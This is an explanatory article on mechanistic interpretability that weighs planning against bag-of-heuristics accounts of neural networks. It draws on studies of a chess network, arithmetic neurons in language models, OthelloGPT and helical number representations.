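# Bag-of-heuristics explanations of apparent planning in neural networks

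## What the two explanations claim

Some neural networks produce outputs that make sense only in light of what comes later. For example, a chess network gives up a piece and wins soon afterwards, or a language model picks a word that sets up a rhyme. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs, have two explanations for this behaviour. Either the network plans, or training has given it many narrow rules of thumb, a "bag of heuristics", whose combined effect resembles planning.

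Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, use a chess puzzle as their running example. White moves a knight to the square g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. This sequence is the position's principal variation, meaning the best play for both sides. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

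Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine. In normal play, Leela combines this network with a separate search program that tries out possible continuations. On its own, the network takes in one board and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass, which is one run from input to output with no intermediate steps written out. Any calculation of the pawn's capture and the rook's reply would therefore have to happen inside the network.

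According to the planning explanation, the network internally represents the later rook move to h4, and that representation raises the probability of moving the knight to g6 now. According to the heuristic explanation, the network uses only features of the present board. One learned rule might favour knight moves beside a boxed-in king, another might favour sacrifices when a rook can swing across the board, and hundreds more might have small effects, which on this board happen to add up in favour of g6. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, as a move that a network could learn to favour from its geometry alone.

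### Planning and look-ahead

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning in a way that a given network could fail to meet. They studied an agent that had learned by trial and reward to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and that had no built-in model of its environment. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms such plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. In the chess puzzle, the network would be planning if it represented the sequence knight, pawn, rook internally, computed that the sequence ends in mate, and gave the knight move its high probability for that reason.

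As Bush and colleagues point out, other fields define planning in much the same way. Classical AI treats it as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. Neuroscientists describe it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually add that the agent must consult an explicit world model, a component that simulates what each action would do. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and ask only that the agent predict consequences somehow. Under their definition, a network without an explicit world model can qualify, so inspecting the architecture can't settle whether a network plans.

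The definition covers only decision-time planning, which happens at the moment of choice. It excludes background planning, in which an agent uses a world model during training to improve its later reactions.

Look-ahead is weaker than planning. A network looks ahead if it represents a future state or move and uses that representation to choose its present move, even if it doesn't compare alternatives. In the knight sacrifice, it only has to represent the mate on h4 and favour g6 because of it. To plan, it must also consider at least one other move, such as a safe retreat of the knight, predict where that move would lead, and choose based on both predictions. Jenner and colleagues argue that Leela looks ahead along a single line of play, but they leave open whether it compares lines, which they would call search.

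Unified planning is a still stronger notion, in which a single procedure, used across situations, computes the consequences of possible actions and uses them to choose one. A network would not have unified planning if it used one mechanism for rook mates and an unrelated one for knight forks, even if each involved a little look-ahead.

### Three theses in one claim

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes a heuristic as a domain-specific rule of thumb that works most of the time. Classic game programs search through possible continuations and use heuristics to score the positions at the end of them. In the debate about neural networks, the word refers more narrowly to a learned rule that detects a pattern in the current input and raises or lowers certain outputs.

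In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) claim that a language model answers arithmetic prompts with a bag of heuristics, an unordered combination of many independent rules. Each rule responds to some pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and these increases add up to give the right answer the highest score. The paper contrasts this with two other explanations. In one, the model uses a single cohesive algorithm, like the column addition that children learn at school. In the other, it has simply memorised sums and their results.

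Applied to planning, the claim contains three theses:

- The rules are many, and each contributes a little.
- Each rule is specific to a context and stays silent elsewhere.
- No procedure organises the rules. Their outputs simply add up.

People tend to assert or deny the three theses together, but the first two can be true when the third is false. A chess network could have hundreds of rules, each covering one piece on one part of the board, and feed their outputs in a fixed order into a comparison of two lines of play. Its rules would be many and specific, but a procedure would organise them. Hand-written chess engines are a little like this, with separate code for how knights and bishops move and a search that uses all of it. A researcher who finds many specialised neurons in a network has supported the first two theses but not the third, that no procedure organises the rules. The third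 thesis conflicts most directly with planning. Some researchers reject the contrast between heuristics and planning as badly posed.

The bag-of-heuristics explanation is deflationary because, if it is right, a network could play the move that leads to mate without representing the mate. The two explanations also predict different behaviour in unfamiliar positions. Rules tied to patterns should help when a pattern has its usual consequence and mislead when it does not, whereas a procedure that computes consequences should carry over to any position where the rules of chess hold. A bag of heuristics is not necessarily the simpler hypothesis, because thousands of separate rules may take up more of a network's capacity than one compact procedure. Whether training tends to find the rules or the procedure is an empirical question.

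### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their parts the way many later studies do. A transformer splits its input into positions. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In the chess network Leela, each position holds one of the board's 64 squares.

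Every position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the input at that position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream after the last layer determines the network's output.

A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads work in parallel and move information between positions. A head might, for example, copy the name of a landmark from the middle of a sentence to its end, where the model must produce the next word. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. Nikankin and colleagues therefore treat neurons as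 small memories that pair a pattern with a response, which makes them a natural place to look for heuristics. A neuron might become active when both numbers in a sum are odd, and then push towards answers that are plausible in that case.

A circuit is the subset of these components that carries out a given task.

### Why heuristics are plausible beforehand

One argument for the bag of heuristics comes from the architecture alone. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers in which, as in a transformer, every block adds its output to its input. If y₀ is the input and f₁ the first block, the result is y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀). The second block gives

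y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

In a residual network, information can pass through each block or skip it, so a network of n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Few of these paths pass through nearly every block. With 54 blocks, more than 95 percent of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks.

Veit and colleagues then deleted parts of trained networks to test how much the paths depend on each other. Deleting one block from a residual network removes half of all paths, but in most cases it hardly changed the error. In VGG, an older design with a single path from input to output, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance. As they deleted more blocks from a residual network, the error rose smoothly, as it does when models are removed from an ensemble. A bag of heuristics would look roughly like this sum of many short, loosely coupled computations, and Jenner and colleagues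 cite the result as a reason to take that explanation seriously.

The additive architecture makes a bag of heuristics easy to build, but it does not rule out an organised procedure. Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are not strict ensembles. In the formula, f₂ acts on y₀ and f₁(y₀) together, so its contribution does not in general split into one part for each. The "shallow" paths can also be fairly deep. In a network of 110 layers, most of the training signal travelled along paths 10 to 34 layers deep, while Leela's whole policy network has 15 layers. For transformers, Elhage and colleagues expanded toy models without MLPs in a similar way. A model with one attention layer is an ensemble of simple statistics, such as which word tends to follow the present one given some earlier word. With two layers, heads can build on the output of other heads, which allows mechanisms that one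 layer cannot support.

Another argument comes from training. If a slow search has already evaluated the moves in millions of chess positions, one can train a network to output those evaluations directly. This is called amortisation. The search takes place before or during training, and afterwards the network approximates its answer without repeating it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in each position from 10 million human games, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters on the resulting 15 billion estimates of winning chances. To play, their best program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate, with no explicit search. It reached grandmaster level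 in fast games against humans. Leela's policy network similarly learned from searches that an earlier model had run.

Training of this kind rewards a right answer however the network reaches it, whether through a large enough stock of rules about what strong moves look like or through an internal search, if the network has room for one. Ruoss and colleagues seem right to argue that memorisation cannot explain their network's strength, because virtually every new game reaches positions that were not in the training data. They also suggest that large transformers can absorb an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. Their evidence supports this if it means that the network reproduces the algorithm's outputs fairly well. It does not show whether the network carries out a search of its own, because heuristics also generalise to new positions.

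### Reading and changing activations

Behaviour alone often fits both explanations, so researchers read or change the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers in this field tend to conclude more than their methods support. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

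To probe the chess network, a researcher runs it on thousands of boards, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict from them where the third move will land. If the probe succeeds on new boards, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned random labels to words and trained probes on those as well. A linear probe that identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy still reached 71.2 percent on the random labels, so only the difference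 between the two figures is evidence about the network's representation.

To test by ablation whether the knight sacrifice depends on a certain attention head, a researcher sets the head's output to zero, or to its average over many boards, and checks whether the probability of g6 falls. A large fall shows that the output depends on the head, but not what the head contributes. A small fall does not show that the head is irrelevant, because other components may compensate for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads that are normally inactive but become active when others fail; in one study, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss. Overlapping heuristics would compensate for each other in a similar way.

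Activation patching replaces an activation, whereas ablation deletes it. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". They run the model on "The Louvre is in", save an activation, and insert it at the same place in the Colosseum run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Because the two sentences share their language and grammar, the test excludes activations that carry only that shared information, which ablation cannot do.

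Patching an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and patching in the reverse direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the intact run changes nothing. A successful patch therefore doesn't show that the patched component is the only mechanism, and the result applies only to the kinds of input the researcher tried.

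An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect on the output is predicted in advance from a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two and stores it at a particular location. To test this, researchers run the network on 4, 5, 6, save the activation at that location, and insert it at the same location when they run the network on 1, 2, 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Agreement over all pairs of inputs shows that the location plays the role of the hypothesised variable. Of these methods, interchange intervention comes closest to testing for an algorithm.

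How much the test shows depends largely on how freely the researcher may match activations to variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, one can map any network onto any algorithm if the matching is unrestricted. Most studies allow only linear maps, which keeps the test meaningful but assumes that networks encode the relevant information linearly.

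To steer a model toward politeness, a researcher averages its activations over polite replies and over rude ones, takes the difference as a direction v, and adds a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model writes. *VIAS* (2026) writes this as h ← h + αv, where h is the stream at some layer and α sets the strength. If the replies become more polite, the researcher has found a way to control politeness. Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model itself computes with v, because steering may work through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) supports this caution. Its steering vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models, and in the language model Qwen, a vector built for a different task had at least as large an effect (0.665) as the right one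 (0.544).

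## Neuron-by-neuron studies of arithmetic and Othello

The most detailed evidence for bags of heuristics comes from two tasks that require no look-ahead. The answer to a subtraction depends only on the numbers in the prompt, and the legality of a move in the board game Othello depends only on the current board. Studies of these tasks can show that a trained network reaches correct answers by combining many narrow rules, but because neither task involves planning, they can't show that apparent planning works the same way.

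### Locating the arithmetic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues introduced the term "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic in October 2024. They studied four language models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training on arithmetic. They mostly analyzed Llama3-8B, which represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. Their running example is the prompt "226 - 68 =". The model has to output 158 as one token, so it must do the whole calculation in one forward pass.

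To find the components that matter, they ran the model on a second prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and patched activations from that run into the first, one attention head or MLP layer at a time. A component scored highly if the patch made 38 much more likely or 158 much less likely. Few attention heads scored highly. Three of them matter for all four operators: one copies the first number to the final position, at the equals sign, another copies the operator there, and the third copies the second number. The MLP layers in the second half of the model then process the combined information. A probe could read the correct answer with high accuracy only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

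Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether these components are sufficient. They replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages over all arithmetic prompts and measured how well the correct answer held up. Their measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to all tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let NL(c) be the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, when only the circuit c keeps its own activations. The circuit's faithfulness is

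F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component averaged out. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than the averages. The arithmetic circuit reached 0.96 on average. Addition, subtraction and division needed six attention heads each, while multiplication needed 20 and reached only 0.90. Because the measure compares logits and does not count right answers, a circuit could score 0.96 and still rank a wrong number first on some prompts.

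This circuit still contained every MLP layer in full. Nikankin and colleagues then patched single neurons and found that very few have a large effect. In the second half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness, which comes to 3,200 neurons per operator over 16 layers. The study used numbers from 0 to 300, which allow 90,601 different additions, so there are too few neurons for each addition to have its own. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it.

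### How narrow rules add up to 158

An MLP layer adds a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … to the residual stream, where aₙ is the activation of neuron n and vₙ is its fixed vector. If u is the direction that the model's last step uses to compute the logit of 158, neuron n contributes roughly aₙ(vₙ · u) to that logit. Researchers can therefore study which prompts make aₙ large and which numbers vₙ promotes. For the first, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for all pairs of numbers. For the second, they applied the model's last step directly to vₙ, a technique called the logit lens.

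For "226 - 68 =", one of the active neurons is number 12439 in layer 24. It responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. That helps 158, but it also helps 157 and 171. Other neurons respond to other patterns, which Nikankin and colleagues sorted into types:

- Range rules respond when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
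- Modulo rules respond to a remainder, for example when the first number is even.
- Digit-pattern rules respond to particular digits in particular places, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- A few rules fit none of these types. One responds when both numbers are equal and, in subtraction, promotes 0. Some division neurons promote a handful of unrelated results.

A made-up example shows how such rules could together single out one answer. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 whole numbers. A modulo rule for results with remainder 3 when divided by 5 favours six of them: 153, 158, 163, 168, 173 and 178. A rule for even results favours three of those six, and a digit-pattern rule for a 5 in the tens place favours only 158. In the model, the rules raise logits rather than eliminate candidates, so 158 can still have the highest logit when one of the neurons fails to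 respond.

Nikankin and colleagues call the combination of heuristics unordered, but by their own description, some rules feed others. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often do not promote plausible answers. Their vectors seem to encode features for later layers instead, and Nikankin and colleagues call them indirect heuristics. The first MLP layer also processes each number separately and adds features to it, such as whether it is greater than 100 or ends in 8.

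The explanation also doesn't establish how a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 gets information about the difference between 226 and 68. Detecting a range is fairly easy, since a neuron can take a weighted sum of the two numbers and respond when it is large enough. Detecting remainders of the result is harder. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that later neurons use the features from the first MLP layer, but they do not trace this step. A rival account's proposed explanation is that models place numbers on a helix and add them by combining angles.

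For each operator, Nikankin and colleagues checked each of the 3,200 neurons against every rule. They compared all the prompts that match the rule with an equal number of prompts to which the neuron responds most strongly. For rules that promote answers directly, they weighted the responses by how much the neuron promotes the right answer. If the two sets of prompts overlapped by at least 60 percent, they counted the neuron as implementing the rule. By this standard, 91 percent of the neurons implemented at least one rule.

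That figure is somewhat uncertain. Some neurons may match a rule by accident because the catalogue of rules is long, with 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for the modulo rules alone. Nikankin and colleagues also had no known correct labels to check against and chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand.

### Removing the rules

Ablations give stronger evidence because they test whether a neuron's label predicts its effect on the model's answers. Nikankin and colleagues removed all neurons of one heuristic type at a time, then tested the model on 100 prompts that matched the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on the others.

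They give two reasons why the model still answered most matching prompts correctly. Some neurons do not respond to every prompt that matches their rule, and each prompt also matches several other rules, which continue to promote the answer. In a second experiment, they therefore identified all the rules that should apply to a given prompt, based on its numbers and correct result, and removed the neurons that best fit those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

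One can therefore predict from the numbers in a prompt which neurons the model needs to answer it. This is evidence that the rules are many and specific, but not that no procedure organises them. A program that did column subtraction by looking up digit differences in a table would be following a procedure, yet deleting the entries for one problem's digits would make it fail on that problem while leaving it able to solve many others.

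The model's mistakes only partly fit the bag-of-heuristics explanation. If Llama3-8B failed because it had too few heuristics, the prompts it gets wrong should match fewer heuristic neurons than the prompts it gets right. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts of each kind and found that the prompts it got wrong matched more. But these neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower when the model failed, so the heuristics were present but promoted the correct answer too weakly.

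The heuristics may also have replaced an earlier mechanism, or a different one may have been forming alongside them. To check, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest at which it did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. Across these versions, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution, and removing the matching neurons destroyed accuracy throughout. They found no sign of a competing mechanism. But even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B was only 30 percent accurate in addition and 4 percent in subtraction, compared with 97 and 96 percent for Llama3-8B, so it may never have developed the mechanism a better model would use.

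Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rule types by looking at activation plots. The types are therefore limited to patterns that people recognise, and the neurons that fit none of them may follow rules that nobody has described. They also studied only models that combine several digits into one token, whereas the methods people learn at school work on separate digits. Models that process one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

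### Heuristics as parts of digit circuits

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) proposes that many heuristic neurons belong to larger circuits, each of which handles one digit of the answer. A neuron for even results would then belong to the units-digit circuit, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 would belong to the hundreds-digit circuit.

They looked for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one place. For example, 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 both require 7 + 1 in the units place. A neuron that responds similarly to all such sums, and differently to sums with other units digits, is a candidate for the units circuit. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the three digit circuits, far more than the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The sets for different digits were largely distinct.

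Baeumel and colleagues then swapped activations between prompts. For example, with 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, inserting the source's activations into the units circuit should change 578 to 573 if that circuit affects only the units digit. In Llama 3 8B, these swaps produced the expected hybrid answer in 51 percent of cases for the units digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. The circuits were also imperfectly separated. In the smaller model, swapping the units circuit raised the probability of the intended hybrid by 31 percentage points, but it also raised that of an answer with both the tens and the units digit of the source by 11 points.

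This is evidence for some organisation among the rules, though not for the column addition taught in school, which works from right to left and carries a 1 whenever a column reaches ten. The main experiments avoided sums with carries, so Baeumel and colleagues ran a separate test. They inserted units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into the run on 347 + 231. If the units circuit also passed on the carry, the answer should have moved from 578 towards 582, but it moved mainly towards 572. The digit circuits therefore seem to work in parallel and largely independently, and the model must handle carries elsewhere.

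The evidence for a link to the heuristic neurons comes from a small qualitative study. Baeumel and colleagues plotted the responses of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit in each of ten layers and found many of the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues had described, usually in the expected circuit. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. Baeumel and colleagues call these findings preliminary. If they hold up, a list of narrow rules still accurately describes single neurons but leaves out how the neurons are grouped.

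Baeumel and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token and so only has to produce the first digit of the answer at the equals sign. At that position they found a large circuit for the hundreds digit, a smaller one for the tens digit that largely disappears after a few layers, and none for the units digit. Nikankin and colleagues were right to suspect that the way a model splits numbers into tokens affects its mechanism. The split changes the task, since Gemma can leave the remaining digits to later forward passes.

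### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

A rule could be specific to certain numbers or to the form in which a problem appears. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (July 2026) tested the second possibility by giving three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Performance varied with the form. Llama-3-8B solved 97 percent of the multiplications in code, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in word problems.

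For each form, Naganna and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done, and looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and declined as they included more, so the most important neurons tend to matter for all three forms and the less important ones more often matter for only one.

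They then replaced the activations of all neurons in the later layers, except the shared ones, with their averages, and left attention and the earlier layers intact. Keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance in addition and subtraction. Removing only the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

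Naganna and colleagues also collected calculations that a model solved in one form and failed in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each form.

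The repair may have worked simply because the transplant delivered the finished answer, since both runs contained the same two numbers and the copied neurons write the answer into the residual stream. The repair shows that these neurons have the same effect on the rest of the model in both forms, but it is less clear whether the original failure began in them. For example, the model might have failed to bring the right numbers from a word problem to the final position, in which case the heuristic neurons were working correctly on bad input.

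This finding weakens the thesis that each rule is specific to a context and inactive elsewhere. If "context" means the form of the problem, the most important rules are not specific to it. They are still specific to numerical patterns, because a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 does not respond to a result of 40. On average, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three forms. That is well above the 1 to 5 percent expected by chance, and neurons with several labels can agree on most of them without matching exactly, but many neurons evidently respond somewhat differently to code than to words. The study provides no evidence against the thesis that the rules' outputs merely add up, since an unorganised bag of rules could also handle all three forms.

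### Local rules in OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on games of random legal moves. It receives the list of moves so far, but not the board or the rules, and predicts which moves are legal next with more than 99 percent accuracy.

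Earlier work had shown that linear probes can recover the board from OthelloGPT's activations. From the end of the fourth layer, they identify with over 99 percent accuracy whether a square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds one of the opponent's. Changing the activations along the probes' directions changes the predicted moves accordingly. OthelloGPT thus reconstructs the board and uses it to find legal moves, but these results don't show whether it learned to do so through a compact version of the rules or a long list of special cases.

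An interim study from July 2024 tried to answer this by examining single neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which extends that study, describes one of the rules the earlier work found. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, neuron 421 in layer 1 shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". A neuron in layer 0 inhibits neuron 421 when B4 is empty.

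This rule applies to one line of squares and does not carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It also checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not whose discs are on them, so it sometimes gives the wrong result and later layers have to correct it. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces the mechanism in detail and argues that it operates across all games. It treats the idea that many such small circuits compute the whole board state as a natural hypothesis, not an established result.

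The 2024 study had much broader evidence for the step from the board to legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 board patterns can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers treated neurons as detectors for these patterns and rated them by F1, a score that is high only if a neuron is active nearly every time one of its patterns is present and rarely otherwise. On 60,000 boards, 610 neurons detected a set of patterns for one move with an F1 above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2 percent of all patterns. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that detect patterns for more than one move, coverage rose to 90.6 percent.

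Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it detects by 1.5 percent on average and raised that of other squares by only 0.03 percent, as one would expect if each rule contributes a little. In the last layer, removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15 percent on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The researchers guessed that this evens out the probabilities, because a model trained on random legal moves does best if it gives each legal move the same chance.

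Suppression seems to be common in OthelloGPT. The model's representation of a single square often swings back and forth between early layers, as if fallible rules were overriding each other until the correct ones outweighed the rest. The researchers based this claim partly on anecdotal inspection. Their best guess was that OthelloGPT uses a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

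The word "heuristic" fits one half of the computation better than the other. The rule for A4 is a rule of thumb, since it is often right and sometimes wrong. By contrast, a complete and accurate set of pattern detectors would be the game's rule for legal moves, written out case by case, because a move in Othello is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present.

Singh and colleagues later automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activation. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree at most four questions deep explained more than 70 percent of the variation. OthelloGPT still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they deleted the neurons.

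They also tested whether a neuron's rule predicts which moves depend on it. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They removed the neurons for the first pattern and compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the second. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of positions with the first pattern and 8 percent of those with the second. It fell below a hundredth in 7.7 percent and 0.76 percent, respectively.

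The neurons do what their trees describe, but in about two-thirds of the diagonal cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also contribute. They suspect that many of the neurons in layer 5 that did not fit a short tree well, which were more than half of the layer, take part in more distributed computations. They also cite Maar (2025), who found circuits in OthelloGPT that carry changes in disc ownership across the whole board from one move to the next. This is mild evidence against a pure bag of heuristics, because such circuits are global rather than made up of local rules.

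### What a transformer could do instead

The local rules would be stronger evidence if OthelloGPT could have used a better algorithm. A transformer can't run the obvious one, which starts with the opening position and updates the board after every move, for up to 60 moves. When OthelloGPT processes move 20, its third layer can use what the first two layers computed for earlier moves, but not what higher layers computed for them. If the board after move 19 is complete only in layer 5, the model can use it for move 20 only from layer 6 onwards, and by then the board after move 20 should also be complete.

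This rules out a single component that takes the finished board and works out which discs to flip. The model has to reconstruct the board from partly processed information, and one way to do this is to apply rules that are probably right and make corrections later.

General rules would not obviously save many neurons either. A person can learn what a trapped line looks like and search the board for it, but OthelloGPT has to check every line in the same forward pass, using separate neurons for each. A general rule implemented separately at a hundred places may need as many neurons as a hundred local rules.

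If this argument is right, local rules may be close to the best that a transformer of this size can do, and finding them is weak evidence about whether training generally favours heuristics over algorithms. It is then also harder to say what an algorithm would look like inside such a network, since even hardware circuits that add exactly consist of simple local operations.

### Shared boards and conflicting rules

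Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, studied how far the representations in such models depend on context. They trained OthelloGPT-style transformers on mixtures of two games. One variant keeps Othello's rules but scrambles the names of the squares. In another, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. In a third, trapped discs disappear from the board, and the rule for legal moves also differs.

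The models used similar board representations for the two games. Chawla and colleagues took the directions that a probe had learned for ordinary Othello and used them to alter the board representation during another game, which worked nearly as well as using directions learned for that game. With scrambled names, the model learned the same arrangement of squares twice, in two orientations. The two sets of directions at first looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a suitable rotation raised the similarity to 0.98. The same procedure gives only about 0.68 for random directions.

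As with the arithmetic neurons, the network's computation depends less on surface form than it would if the network had learned only isolated associations. However, this finding concerns the board representation, and many local rules could produce a shared representation of the board just as well as a general procedure could.

Chawla and colleagues also found a mechanism that determines which game's rules apply. Ordinary Othello and the variant in which only the outermost discs change colour often allow the same opening moves but lead to different boards. In the model trained on both, the MLP in layer 4 marks the squares on which the two boards would differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes this information on. The researchers steered this circuit on openings that fit both games and measured the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of them. Without steering, 48 percent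 of the probability on such moves went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Steering towards ordinary Othello raised this to 68 percent, and steering towards the variant lowered it to 1 percent. Steering the next most important head in the same layer changed nothing.

Here a separate component controls which of two sets of rules takes effect. This is a small amount of organisation, and most predictions hardly depend on it. After the researchers removed the component, the model still put 96.4 percent of its probability on legal moves, compared with 99.9 percent before. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.15 percent.

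## Shared number representations in addition

Nikankin and colleagues started from single neurons and concluded that language models do arithmetic without an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), starting from how models represent numbers. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the Llama model in the neuron catalogue.

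### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream after its first layer. The numbers up to 99 lay roughly along a line, in order of size. The activations also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so that numbers with the same last digit resembled each other. One formula describes both regularities. If h(a) is the residual stream at the position of the number a, then

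h(a) ≈ C · B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

B(a) is a list of nine values, and C is a matrix, fitted to the model's activations, that turns them into a vector. Each pair of cosine and sine, called a Fourier feature, places a on a circle. On the circle of period 10, adding 1 to a turns the point by 36 degrees, so 8, 18 and 28 all lie at 288 degrees. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. The circle of period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd numbers, because sin(πa) is zero for every whole number a.

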